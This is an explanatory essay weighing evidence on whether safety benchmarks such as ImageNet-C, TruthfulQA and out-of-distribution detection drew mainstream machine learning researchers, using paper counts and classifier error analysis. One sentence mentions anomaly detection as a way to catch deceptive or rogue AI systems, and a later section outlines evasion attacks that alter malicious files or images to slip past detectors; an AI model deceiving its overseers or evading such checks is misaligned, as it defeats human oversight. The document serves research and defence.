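# Did Safety Benchmarks Draw Mainstream Machine Learning Researchers? The Evidence

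## The claim and how it could be tested

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. These harms range from everyday malfunctions to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most current AI is built with machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Machine learning researchers measure much of their progress on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets or tasks with an agreed score that anyone can use to compare methods. The best known benchmark in image recognition is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program labels pictures that were not in its training data, and its score is the share it gets right.

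By 2022 some safety researchers were arguing that benchmarks could also recruit people. If a safety concern were turned into a dataset with a score, they reasoned, mainstream machine learning researchers would work on it. "Mainstream" here means someone who publishes at the main machine learning venues and had no earlier tie to AI safety organizations, funders or literature.

### The claim and its reasons

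Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made the claim most directly in *Devising ML Metrics*, a post drafted in 2022 for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Hendrycks directs the center, and Woodside was its first employee. "Metrics drive the ML field," they wrote, so anyone who wants to popularize a new subfield must define metrics that track progress on its problems. They argued that turning those metrics into benchmarks would be "crucial to capturing the attention of researchers". Hendrycks, the claim's main advocate, had already built several benchmarks, some of them for safety problems, so part of the evidence for the claim comes from his own work.

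The claim is hard to refute because it is conditional. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that a single defect, such as high cost or clumsy software, could leave a benchmark with no influence, and that researchers mostly choose benchmarks that are already widely used. Defenders of the claim can therefore always say that a dataset nobody adopted was badly designed. A fair test has to judge the design by criteria fixed beforehand, and the post provides many.

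Most of the rules concern the score. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted a test set large enough to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which in practice means at least a few thousand examples. A test set of 1,000 questions is too small because, for a model that answers half of them correctly, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than a one-point gain. With 10,000 questions, it falls to 0.5. They also wanted a clear floor and ceiling (figures for random guessing and human performance) and one overall number, even for a benchmark that covers several quite different categories.

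Small gains matter because they are what most researchers can produce. A researcher who can show a dependable one-point improvement has a result to submit to a conference, and others can build on it. Hendrycks and Woodside advised benchmark designers to demonstrate the first improvement themselves by including in the original paper a trivial method and a modified one that beats it. Scores should start low, because a researcher who sees 90% will assume that little is left to do.

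Other advice was about making benchmarks easy for newcomers to use. A benchmark that combines language, vision and robotics-style learning will have few users, because few people have all of those skills. Human graders cost money, and academics need an ethics board's approval to use them. The choice of software package can also exclude people, because some industry laboratories ban common packages for security reasons.

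The remaining reason is that a researcher can work on a benchmark without accepting, or even hearing, an argument about human extinction. Hendrycks explained this strategy in *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* (October 2021), an issue of the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, a digest for safety researchers ("x-risk" means existential risk). He wanted more than a third of the machine learning community to work on safety, and he expected interesting problems and prestige to win people over where "alignment philosophy arguments" would fail. In the fifth post of their series *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), Hendrycks and Woodside added that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

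That reasoning is hard to check because, if the strategy works as intended, many of its recruits will never write "AI safety" or "existential risk", and their papers will look just like those of people who would have worked on the topic anyway. A single paper may also combine several lures, such as an interesting problem, a prestigious coauthor and a benchmark, so a newcomer's decision to follow it into the field doesn't show which one attracted them.

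### Two agendas written for a machine learning audience

Researchers had begun recasting safety concerns as general research problems before anyone stated the claim about metrics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) addressed a public debate that had centered on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. They used the example of a fictional office-cleaning robot, which might switch off its own vision if rewarded for seeing no mess, or bring harsh cleaning materials into an office if trained in factories. Each example illustrated one of five general research problems, and the paper proposed experiments for each problem. For safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without disastrous trials, it suggested a suite of simulated environments that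 could serve as a benchmark.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledged a "large and diverse literature" in machine learning on accidents. It called safe exploration arguably the most studied of its problems and found less earlier work on problems caused by a wrong objective. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), the original paper surveyed and sorted 170 papers. The agenda therefore grouped much existing research under the heading of safety.

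Five years later, two of the same authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, wrote a successor with Hendrycks and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) sorted the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers the institutions and computer networks around an AI system. It gave a motivation and a list of things to try for each. Several of the suggestions are requests for benchmarks, including tests built from rare and extreme events. The motivating cases include the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 and a stop sign printed on a shirt, which a self-driving car should ignore.

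In the Alignment Newsletter Podcast issue, Hendrycks told safety readers that the paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and left existential risks implicit or only hinted at them. He then explained how each problem related to those risks. For example, the paper recommends anomaly detection to its conference audience as a way to warn human operators and catch misuse, and Hendrycks added for safety readers that it could also help detect deceptive or rogue AI systems.

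### Four problems in plain terms

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model err. For example, an attacker might edit a malicious file until a malware detector lets it through. Researchers usually study a narrower version with images. They limit the attacker to a change $\delta$ smaller than a small limit $b$ and measure the classifier's lowest probability of being correct, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$, where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the image and $y$ its correct label. Hendrycks and colleagues warned against focusing too heavily on this version, since a real attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Researchers may therefore concentrate on a simplified version of a problem and neglect the rest.

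Corruption robustness concerns accidents, such as fog obscuring a street camera's view. A model is robust in this sense if it keeps its accuracy when blur, noise or weather degrades its inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined it as average accuracy over a set $C$ of common corruptions, $E_{c\sim C}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$. Their dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet pictures. To get the score, they add up a model's errors over the five severities of each corruption, divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and average over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better; ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. The benchmark gave researchers a single number to improve for what had been a loose worry about bad conditions. Hendrycks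 and Dietterich made clear that the worry was older. Speech researchers had long tested their systems on noisy recordings, and several groups had already shown that blur and noise make image classifiers fail.

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. A classifier trained on 500 species of insect should flag a 501st as unfamiliar rather than confidently label it as one of the 500. Hendrycks and the computer scientist Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It takes the highest probability the classifier assigns to any category and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The method takes little compute and leaves much room for improvement, so it is close to ideal as the first baseline for a benchmark.

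A language model is truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model in the main experiments was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Lin, Hilton and Evans counted "No comment" as truthful, so they also scored informativeness. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

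TruthfulQA breaks two of the design rules in *Devising ML Metrics*. It has only 817 questions, so a score of 58% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and its main version relies on human graders. Lin and colleagues reduced that reliance by adding a multiple-choice version and an automatic grader that agreed with human graders 90 to 96% of the time. If TruthfulQA still drew newcomers, the two rules matter less than Hendrycks and Woodside supposed.

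The boundary of truthfulness research is also unclear. Hendrycks and Woodside distinguished truthfulness from honesty, which requires only that a model output what it holds to be true, and noted that work on truthfulness usually includes plain accuracy. A count of truthfulness research could therefore include almost anyone trying to make a language model more accurate.

### What a rising paper count can hide

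The claim predicts that researchers will enter safety topics after a benchmark appears, not only that more papers will be published on them. Entry means that a researcher starts work on a safety problem after working on something else, or begins a career on one. Examples include a vision specialist who leaves object detection for adversarial defenses and a doctoral student whose first project is on out-of-distribution detection.

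The number of safety papers can also rise because researchers relabel their work. A group that has studied anomaly detection for a decade may start calling the same research safety, perhaps because the word has become respectable or helps with a grant. A new technical term can also create apparent growth in a keyword search. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and repurposed existing datasets to test such detection. A search for the phrase will find almost nothing from before 2016, however many people were working on closely related problems.

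Sometimes the analyst counting papers relabels work that its authors still describe as they always have. An analyst who files every matching paper under the headings of the 2016 agenda will count many people as safety researchers who never used the term. The total then depends on how broadly the analyst interprets the headings, and it can jump when a new analyst takes over.

Machine learning as a whole has grown too, so a topic that only keeps its share of the field will produce more papers every year. Finally, researchers may move from one safety topic to another. Someone who switches from reward hacking to truthfulness adds to the literature on truthfulness without increasing the number of people working on safety.

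The total number of papers on a topic can settle little. In an invented example, a topic grows from 100 papers a year to 400 while the whole field doubles. The topic would have reached 200 if it had only kept pace, so 100 of the 300 extra papers match the field's growth and 200 remain to be explained. The three mixtures below, also invented, fit the total equally well.

| Source of the 200 papers | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mixture C |
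|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers switching from non-safety topics | 120 | 20 | 10 |
| New students | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Relabeling by authors | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Relabeling by counters | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Researchers moving from other safety topics | 0 | 0 | 120 |

In mixture A, entrants wrote 180 of the 400 papers, which would give some support to the claim that benchmarks drew mainstream researchers to safety. Entrants wrote only 40 in each of mixtures B and C. The total number of papers and the growth rate are the same in all three mixtures.

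Mixture A would still not prove the claim. Some of the students may have joined laboratories that safety funders already supported, in which case the safety ecosystem (the organizations, training programs and funders set up for this work) recruited them. Some of the switchers may have come because of a famous paper or a new grant program that appeared in the same year. Proof would require knowing what these people would have worked on had the benchmark never existed. Counting papers also doesn't measure how many researchers moved, since a handful of prolific groups could account for much of the 180.

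### What each kind of evidence would have to show

Paper counts would support the claim if a topic's share of all machine learning papers, counted the same way throughout, rose after its benchmark appeared. The comparison should include neighboring topics, because the doubling of the whole field is an average, and some topics grew much faster without any help from safety researchers. Even a rise in share that passed these checks would not rule out mixture A, B or C.

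If research on a topic was already growing fast before the topic had a benchmark, the benchmark did not start the growth. Anyone who credits benchmarks with the take-off of adversarial example research therefore has to show that the benchmarks came first. The claim would be supported if a topic drew little research until a dataset was released, and other groups then published a run of papers reporting scores on it. Papers by the benchmark's own makers should be counted separately. The Center for AI Safety post urges makers to keep producing good research on their benchmark after its release, so some of the later papers will be theirs.

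To support the claim, citations would have to show that researchers outside the safety literature build on a benchmark in their own work. They are often weaker evidence than that. Lin and colleagues listed several newer language models that others had already run on TruthfulQA, but a developer who reports a score for a new model has not necessarily started research on truthfulness. Citation clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another heavily, can show whether a benchmark's users read the safety literature, but not why they took an interest in it.

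Researchers' publication records are the closest thing to a direct test of whether benchmarks drew new people into safety research. The best evidence would be someone who had published in other areas, had no ties to safety organizations or funders, started working on the benchmark, and was still working on the problem some years later. Publishing at a mainstream conference is not enough by itself, because researchers with safety ties publish there too. Hendrycks, for example, published at such conferences as a doctoral student, and by 2021 he held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work.

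Workshops and competitions would support the claim if their participants were new to safety research and later published in it, since high attendance alone shows only that people were interested at the time.

Researchers' own accounts are the only evidence of what they would have worked on otherwise. Each account would need to name the dataset that drew the researcher in and the work they would have done instead. These accounts may be wrong, because memory is unreliable and people like to give good reasons for their choices. Recruits may also credit an interesting dataset and never mention safety, which would count as a success under Hendrycks's strategy.

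The remaining comparison is between safety problems that received benchmarks and similar ones that did not, perhaps using the neglectedness ratings that Hendrycks and Woodside published in 2022. Faster growth in the first group would support the claim only if the two groups had been about equally popular and tractable beforehand. This condition is hard to meet because people tend to build benchmarks for problems that already interest them and that they know how to measure.

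## Counts of safety papers

Counts of AI safety papers range from a few hundred to more than 50,000, mostly because researchers defined safety differently. Some definitions leave out much of the work that states safety concerns as progress on a benchmark, so counts based on them can't show whether benchmarks drew anyone to that work.

### What each count includes

The narrowest count, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, covers research motivated by the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. For 2016 to 2020, it lists about 360 items from organizations with a significant safety focus and about 570 others, including blog posts and work from other organizations, which its compilers did not try to cover fully. The database selects work by its motive and, in the complete part, by the author's employer, so it would mostly miss work by an outsider who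 took up adversarial robustness because of a dataset.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* found papers by citation rather than by author. The compiler began with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, then read about 3,000 that it was confident were about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, and the compiler warns that it leans toward the topics of the starting set. It may also miss researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs and cite only other detector papers. This weakens it as a test of the benchmark claim, because Hendrycks hoped to recruit such people.

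Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, avoided this problem by looking for safety topics in a map of all scientific research. The map, made by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts papers into citation clusters. Toner and Acharya took keywords from three summaries of safety research and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They cut the list to 13 after reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster. They then randomly sampled papers from those 13 and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the sample looked relevant.

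Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers: 6,154 on robustness, 5,004 on interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and 4,039 on reward learning (inferring from people what a system should aim for). They made up about 0.8% of the over 1.9 million papers in clusters consisting mostly of AI papers. Applying each cluster's relevance estimate leaves about 12,500 relevant safety papers, but Toner and Acharya also expected to have missed some scattered across other clusters.

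Toner and Acharya openly doubted that reward learning belonged in the count, because much of that work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Including it meant that the people counting the papers relabeled them as safety research. Their keywords also limit what the brief can show about benchmarks. They searched for "adversarial example" but left out "distributional shift", a change between training data and later data, because too many areas of machine learning use the phrase. They had no keyword for out-of-distribution detection, image corruption or truthfulness.

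The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to the same Georgetown center, defines safety research much more broadly, as work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This includes research on adversarial examples, distribution shift, corrupted inputs, explainability, bias and the interaction between people and AI systems. Some people in the safety field dislike broadening the term this way, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

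Under one of ETO's rules of thumb, articles that stress gains on benchmarks as critical evidence of their value are less likely to meet its definition. A paper reporting a one-point improvement on ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark, is on a listed topic, but its focus on a benchmark gain counts against it. ETO may therefore undercount the kind of papers that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted benchmarks to generate, even though it includes their subjects.

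ETO has published three editions of its figures. *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with annual output growing by 315%. *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research. The third edition, for 2019–2024, lists 11,829 safety articles with an American affiliation, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. The same calculation using ETO's country figures for all AI research gives 1.8 to 1.9 million articles and a safety share of about 3%.

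The most recent large count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences. In mid-2026, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: AI safety, in the sense of frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned the safety papers to 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to each paper.

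| Count | Years | How papers qualify | Safety papers | Share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* | 2016–2020 | Motive, and employer for the complete part | About 360 | Not calculated |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Since 2020 | Links to known safety papers, then a model's judgment | Close to 4,000 | Not calculated |
| Toner and Acharya | To 2021 | Citation clusters on three topics | 15,197 | 0.8% |
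| ETO, first edition | 2017–2022 | Broad definition, applied by a classifier | About 30,000 | About 2% |
| ETO, second edition | 2018–2023 | The same | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| ETO, third edition | 2019–2024 | The same | About 56,000 (derived) | About 3% (derived) |
| Conference count | 2019–2026 | Narrow definition, applied by a language model | 2,328 | 4.2% |

The conference count's headline figure probably excludes much of the work at issue. Truthfulness falls in the second class, outside safety. Out-of-distribution detection has no safety subdomain of its own, and the nearest one, monitoring, has only 53 papers over the eight years, so the language model probably classed most detection work under reliability. Adversarial robustness does have a safety subdomain, but the whole safety class contains just 114 papers from 2019 to 2022, while Toner and Acharya's main adversarial example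 cluster had 4,406 papers by 2021. Their corpus was far larger than three conferences, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the language model put much ordinary robustness research outside safety.

Yearly totals for the second class would test the benchmark claim better than the headline figure does, and the compilers have published the data and code behind their results. Someone would have to pick out the papers on truthfulness and out-of-distribution detection and count them by year. Adding the two classes together would not be enough, because the second also contains explainability and general reliability work.

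The conference count may be missing some papers that introduce benchmarks. The *AI for Science paper collection* lists 7,082 papers from the same conferences for 2023, whereas the conference count has 6,619. The difference may arise because the conference count's compilers, who aimed to include main-conference papers, left out the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. If so, the count would include papers that use a new safety benchmark but not always the paper that introduced it.

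### Why 2% and 8.3% do not conflict

Safety papers made up 8.3% of the conference count in 2026, about four times ETO's best-known figure of 2%. The two figures differ mainly because ETO's pools six years ending in 2022 or 2023, while the 8.3% covers only 2026, after several years of rapid growth.

Over the same years, 2019 to 2024, the gap reverses. In the conference count, 585 of 31,566 papers (1.9%) are safety papers, compared with about 3% for ETO. This is expected because ETO's definition of safety includes explainability, bias and most of robustness, while the conference count's definition is much narrower.

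The two corpora also differ. ETO covers all English-language AI research, including much applied work. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* found that medical applications alone make up roughly 10% of this research. Few of those medical articles would appear at ICLR or be mainly about safety. China and India, which together account for over a third of AI articles, also lower the worldwide figure. In ETO's 2019–2024 data, safety articles are about 4.5% of AI articles with an American affiliation, 1.5% of those with a Chinese one and 1.2% of those with an Indian one.

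The conference figure is more useful for judging whether safety has entered the most prestigious part of the field, and ETO's for judging how far topics such as robustness have spread through AI research generally. Neither is a definitive measure of the share of research devoted to safety.

### Growth in volume and growth in share

The conference count gives yearly totals for safety papers and for all accepted papers, so readers can calculate how many safety papers there would have been if their share had stayed at its 2019 level.

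| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share | Safety papers expected at the 2019 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 9 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 12 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 16 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 17 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 22 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 30 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 41 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 40 |

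The number of safety papers grew 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, as the number of accepted papers grew 4.4-fold and the share about safety grew 25-fold. Growth in accepted papers alone would have produced about 40 safety papers in 2026, 959 fewer than the actual count. The 2026 count is also incomplete, because the compilers collected the data before NeurIPS took place. This omission affects the share less than the count, because the three conferences have had similar safety shares.

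The 25-fold increase is measured from only nine safety papers in 2019. If the language model missed another nine that year, the true increase was about 12-fold. Pooling 2019 to 2021 gives a more reliable baseline of 66 papers out of 11,044, or 0.6%, and the 2026 share is 14 times that. The model quite likely missed papers in the early years because the safety class centers on frontier models and misalignment. A robustness paper from 2019 probably described image classifiers and may have used none of the vocabulary that marks a safety paper in 2026.

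The timing offers little support for the benchmark claim. The share stayed at or below 1% through 2022, then nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. By then, the simple baseline for out-of-distribution detection (2016), ImageNet-C (2019) and TruthfulQA (2021) had all been available for years. Chatbots built on large language models reached the general public in late 2022, and ETO found that articles on such models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. A new technology with conspicuous failures could have produced the jump without any benchmark. But the timing is also weak evidence against the claim, because a category that omits most work on those three benchmarks would show little of their effect.

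ETO's data go back further and cover more of the relevant topics. Its 2% figure pools the years together and so doesn't show any trend, but growth rates partly do. The annual number of safety articles slightly more than quadrupled from 2017 to 2022, while AI research as a whole more than doubled, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's share therefore rose, but it can't have much more than doubled.

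Three assumptions give a rough estimate of safety's share of AI papers in each year: safety output grew at a steady rate to 4.15 times its starting level, AI output grew steadily to twice its starting level, and the pooled share was exactly 2%. The interpolated shares are 1.3% in 2017, 1.5% in 2018, 1.7% in 2019, 2.0% in 2020, 2.3% in 2021 and 2.6% in 2022. The real share probably rose a little more slowly, since AI research more than doubled. The Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex, a public dataset, labels each paper as AI or not and as safety or not, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Dividing its count of safety papers by its count of AI papers for each year would give exact shares.

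In ETO's interpolated series, which defines safety broadly, safety was already more than 1% of AI research in 2017, and its share roughly doubled in five years. This growth is far smaller than the 25-fold increase in the conference count, most of which comes from a narrow definition, a very small starting number and the years after 2022.

In the third edition, nine countries rank among the ten largest producers of both AI articles and safety articles. In all nine, ETO's count of safety articles grew faster between 2019 and 2024 than its count of AI articles. In the United States, safety articles increased by 66% and AI articles by 35%, so safety's share of the country's AI output rose by about a fifth. In China, safety articles increased by 365% and AI articles by 119%, so the share roughly doubled. The rise could reflect new researchers taking up safety problems in many countries, or the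 spread of explainability and bias research, which ETO counts as safety and which there were other reasons to pursue.

The three ETO editions do not form one consistent series. American affiliations appear on 40% of safety articles in the first edition, 30% in the second and 21% in the third. Multiplying the last two percentages by the total counts gives about 13,500 American articles for 2018–2023 and 11,829 for 2019–2024. The number should have risen, because the later window replaced 2018 with 2024, a year of higher American output. But ETO had changed its data between the two editions. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes the removal of Web of Science, a large commercial source, from the underlying corpus, and ETO had also reworked its records of authors' affiliations.

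### How classifier errors distort a rare category

Nobody can read 1.8 million articles, so ETO and the conference count's compilers rely on software to decide what is safety research. When the category is rare, even a small error rate matters a great deal. Consider an invented classifier and 10,000 AI papers, of which 200 (2%) are really about safety. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it finds 80% of the safety papers, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly rejects 99% of the rest. It flags 160 real safety papers. It also flags 1% of the 9,800 others, which is 98. The total is 258, and 98 of those, or 38%, are wrong:

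$$\frac{0.01\times 9{,}800}{0.80\times 200+0.01\times 9{,}800}=\frac{98}{258}\approx 38\%.$$

The same errors distort growth. Suppose the field doubles to 20,000 papers while the number of real safety papers stays at 200. The classifier now flags 160 real ones and 198 false ones, so the flagged total rises by 39%, from 258 to 358. The errors can also understate growth in share. If real safety papers rise from 2% to 4% of a field of constant size, their number doubles, but the flagged total rises by only 61%, from 258 to 416. A measured rise in share is therefore more trustworthy than a measured rise in volume, provided the error rates stay the same.

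The published scores for ETO's own classifier are hard to interpret because they depend on labels that researchers did not always agree on. To build the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus reports that when other researchers independently marked 256 of these articles, they agreed with the staff 75% of the time. The finished classifier found 79.8% of the safety articles in its test set, and 73.1% of the articles it flagged were safety articles.

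Those results come from a test set unusually rich in safety research, because ETO had drawn candidates partly from conferences, workshops and repositories close to the subject. ETO reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.3% for safety articles and an average of 82.5% across the two classes, so the score for non-safety articles is 88.7%. Taken together, the scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were safety articles. At that share, 73.1% precision means that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-safety articles.

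ETO's classifier must have a much lower false alarm rate on ordinary AI papers, since a 13% rate across the whole corpus would by itself make safety look like more than a tenth of AI research. Many of the test articles were presumably near misses, which are harder to reject than a routine paper on medical imaging. But the precision of the full count could still be well below or above 73%. If ETO flags 3% of AI articles and finds 80% of the real safety ones, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean that about a third of the flagged articles were flagged wrongly and that the true share is near 2.5%. With a rate of 2%, two-thirds would be flagged wrongly and the true share would be near 1.3%.

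ETO labeled its training articles using rules that included keywords and publication dates. Dates can be a reasonable clue because safety research is young. But if a later date made an article more likely to be labeled as safety research, some of the growth ETO measured was an artifact of the rules.

False positives matter less in the conference count. The language model flagged only nine of 2,701 papers in 2019, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.3% of that year's papers. It is more likely to miss safety papers, or to change what it counts as safety as fashions in the field change. If authors add a line about alignment to the abstract of a routine paper on language models, the model may classify the paper as safety because it is given only titles and abstracts. Such relabeling would raise the share of safety papers as well as their number.

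Language models can also miss work that specialists would recognize. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort papers into topics. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research found about half of it missing from the automated file and two other papers wrongly labelled. The team replied that they had reviewed and corrected the categories before publishing their results. Checking by hand is feasible for papers from a few companies but much harder for 55,794 papers.

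### More papers per researcher

Paper counts have also become a less reliable measure of how many people work on a topic. If 100 researchers each go from writing two papers a year to four, the count doubles even though no one new has joined. AI writing and coding tools have made such increases much easier.

The evidence comes from arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post their papers, often before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly count roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. Boboris also describes a sharp rise in submissions per author per month and says that AI tools are contributing to the increase by speeding up parts of research. 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet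 QbitAI that moderators are also seeing more "salami papers", which split one piece of research into several.

Most of the papers in the conference count come from the years of this inflation. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 2,113 (91%) date from 2024 or later. Peer review limits the effect somewhat, because the conferences still accept only 20% to 30% of submissions, but the number of accepted papers has grown rapidly. ETO's first two editions end before most of the surge, and Toner and Acharya's brief predates it.

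Measuring safety's share of papers instead of their number removes the inflation that affects all topics equally, but not the inflation that arises because some topics are easier to speed up than others. Much safety research now consists of running experiments on existing language models, which software agents can partly automate, whereas robotics groups still have to wait for experiments on physical robots. Safety's share could then rise because its existing researchers gained more from the new tools. No one has measured the size of this effect.

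The choice of comparison group also matters more now. 闻乐 reported that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled overall. If a safety topic tripled over those two years, an analyst could truthfully report that its share of arXiv as a whole rose by about half or that its share of the AI category fell by half.

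On October 1, 2026, arXiv introduced a temporary limit of two new submissions per author per month, including rejected papers, while it works out new norms for AI-assisted authors. The Decoder reported that arXiv had already tightened its moderation of review and position papers in computer science. Both rules change what arXiv accepts but not who works on safety, so a drop in safety preprints after September 2026 might mean only that the most prolific authors had reached the limit.

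## The growth of adversarial robustness research

The adversarial robustness literature was already large when its well-known leaderboard arrived, and early researchers gave reasons other than long-term AI safety for their work. Only an agreed way of scoring attacks on images came early enough that it could have contributed to the field's growth. This weakens what looks like the best case for the claim that benchmarks draw researchers, since the field has more than 16,000 papers and a place in the safety agendas.

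### Sixteen thousand papers

The fullest count comes from a list of arXiv papers on adversarial examples kept by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. It had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has continued the list by training a classifier on Carlini's entries and adding every new arXiv paper that scores at least 40% for similarity to them. This added 2,806 papers between September 15, 2025 and September 1, 2026, for a total of 16,503. The low cut-off makes the newer figure generous, since only about 40 of the 226 papers from August 2026 score 90% or more.

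Older paper counts give a rough idea of how fast the field grew. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, counted more than 150 arXiv papers from the previous two years. Carlini's reading guide for newcomers (2018), last updated in November 2019, pointed to a list of more than 1,000. The October 2021 revision of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) put the number above 3,000, though that sentence may date from the first version a year earlier.

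These counts may use different criteria. If they are comparable, they imply about 6 papers a month in 2016 and 2017, about 40 a month over the next two years, and roughly 180 to 230 a month from then until September 2025. The Waseda continuation averages about 240 a month. Since arXiv's total submissions roughly doubled in the two years to September 2026, adversarial example research has very probably been shrinking as a share of them.

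Toner and Acharya show the start of this growth more clearly. Three of the citation clusters they classed as safety research concern robustness. The largest has 4,406 papers, almost all on making adversarial examples or defending against them, and they judged 96% of a sample relevant, plus or minus ten percentage points. A cluster of 967 papers (82% relevant) covers adversarial examples and attacks on training data, and one of 781 (79%) covers testing and verifying machine learning systems. The three contain almost no papers from before 2014. Growth was slow from 2015 and sped up sharply around 2017, and both American and Chinese output rose rapidly between 2018 and 2020.

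### Computer security came first

Although the clusters may begin in 2014, Biggio and Roli trace the problem to 2004, when security researchers showed that changing a few words in a spam email could get it past a simple filter and leave it readable. NIPS (now NeurIPS) held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and by 2017 a workshop series on AI and security had reached its tenth edition. Biggio and Roli complained that the newer work on deep networks was "re-discovering well-known phenomena".

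The cluster map probably doesn't show this history. It groups papers by citation, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues observed in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most of the newer work on defenses had developed without close connections to the older security research. If the two groups seldom cited each other, the older papers would be in other clusters, and an old problem taken up by a new community would look like a new field.

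One security paper came very close to the later image research. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, studied how an attacker could get a malicious file past a detector. The detector gives each file $x$ a score $g(x)$, with high values for malicious files. Starting from a malicious file $x^0$, the attacker solves

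$$\min_x\; g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ measures how much the file has changed and $d_{\max}$ is the largest change allowed. The method works out which small alteration lowers the score fastest, makes it, and repeats, pulling the file back whenever it strays past the limit. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated it on handwritten digits and then evaded detectors of malicious PDF files.

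This work already had the main ingredients of the later task for image classifiers, including the cap on the size of the change, but it had no single setting that everyone used. The right distance measure depends on the application. A spammer can alter only so many words before the message stops making sense, while someone hiding malicious code in a PDF can add content but not easily remove it.

### A scored task, then a leaderboard

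The two papers that brought the problem to deep learning are also the most cited in Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) found that changes too small to see could make an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy posted a follow-up in December 2014. According to Gilmer and colleagues, it introduced a metric for the classifier's error rate when an attacker can change each image by no more than a fixed amount.

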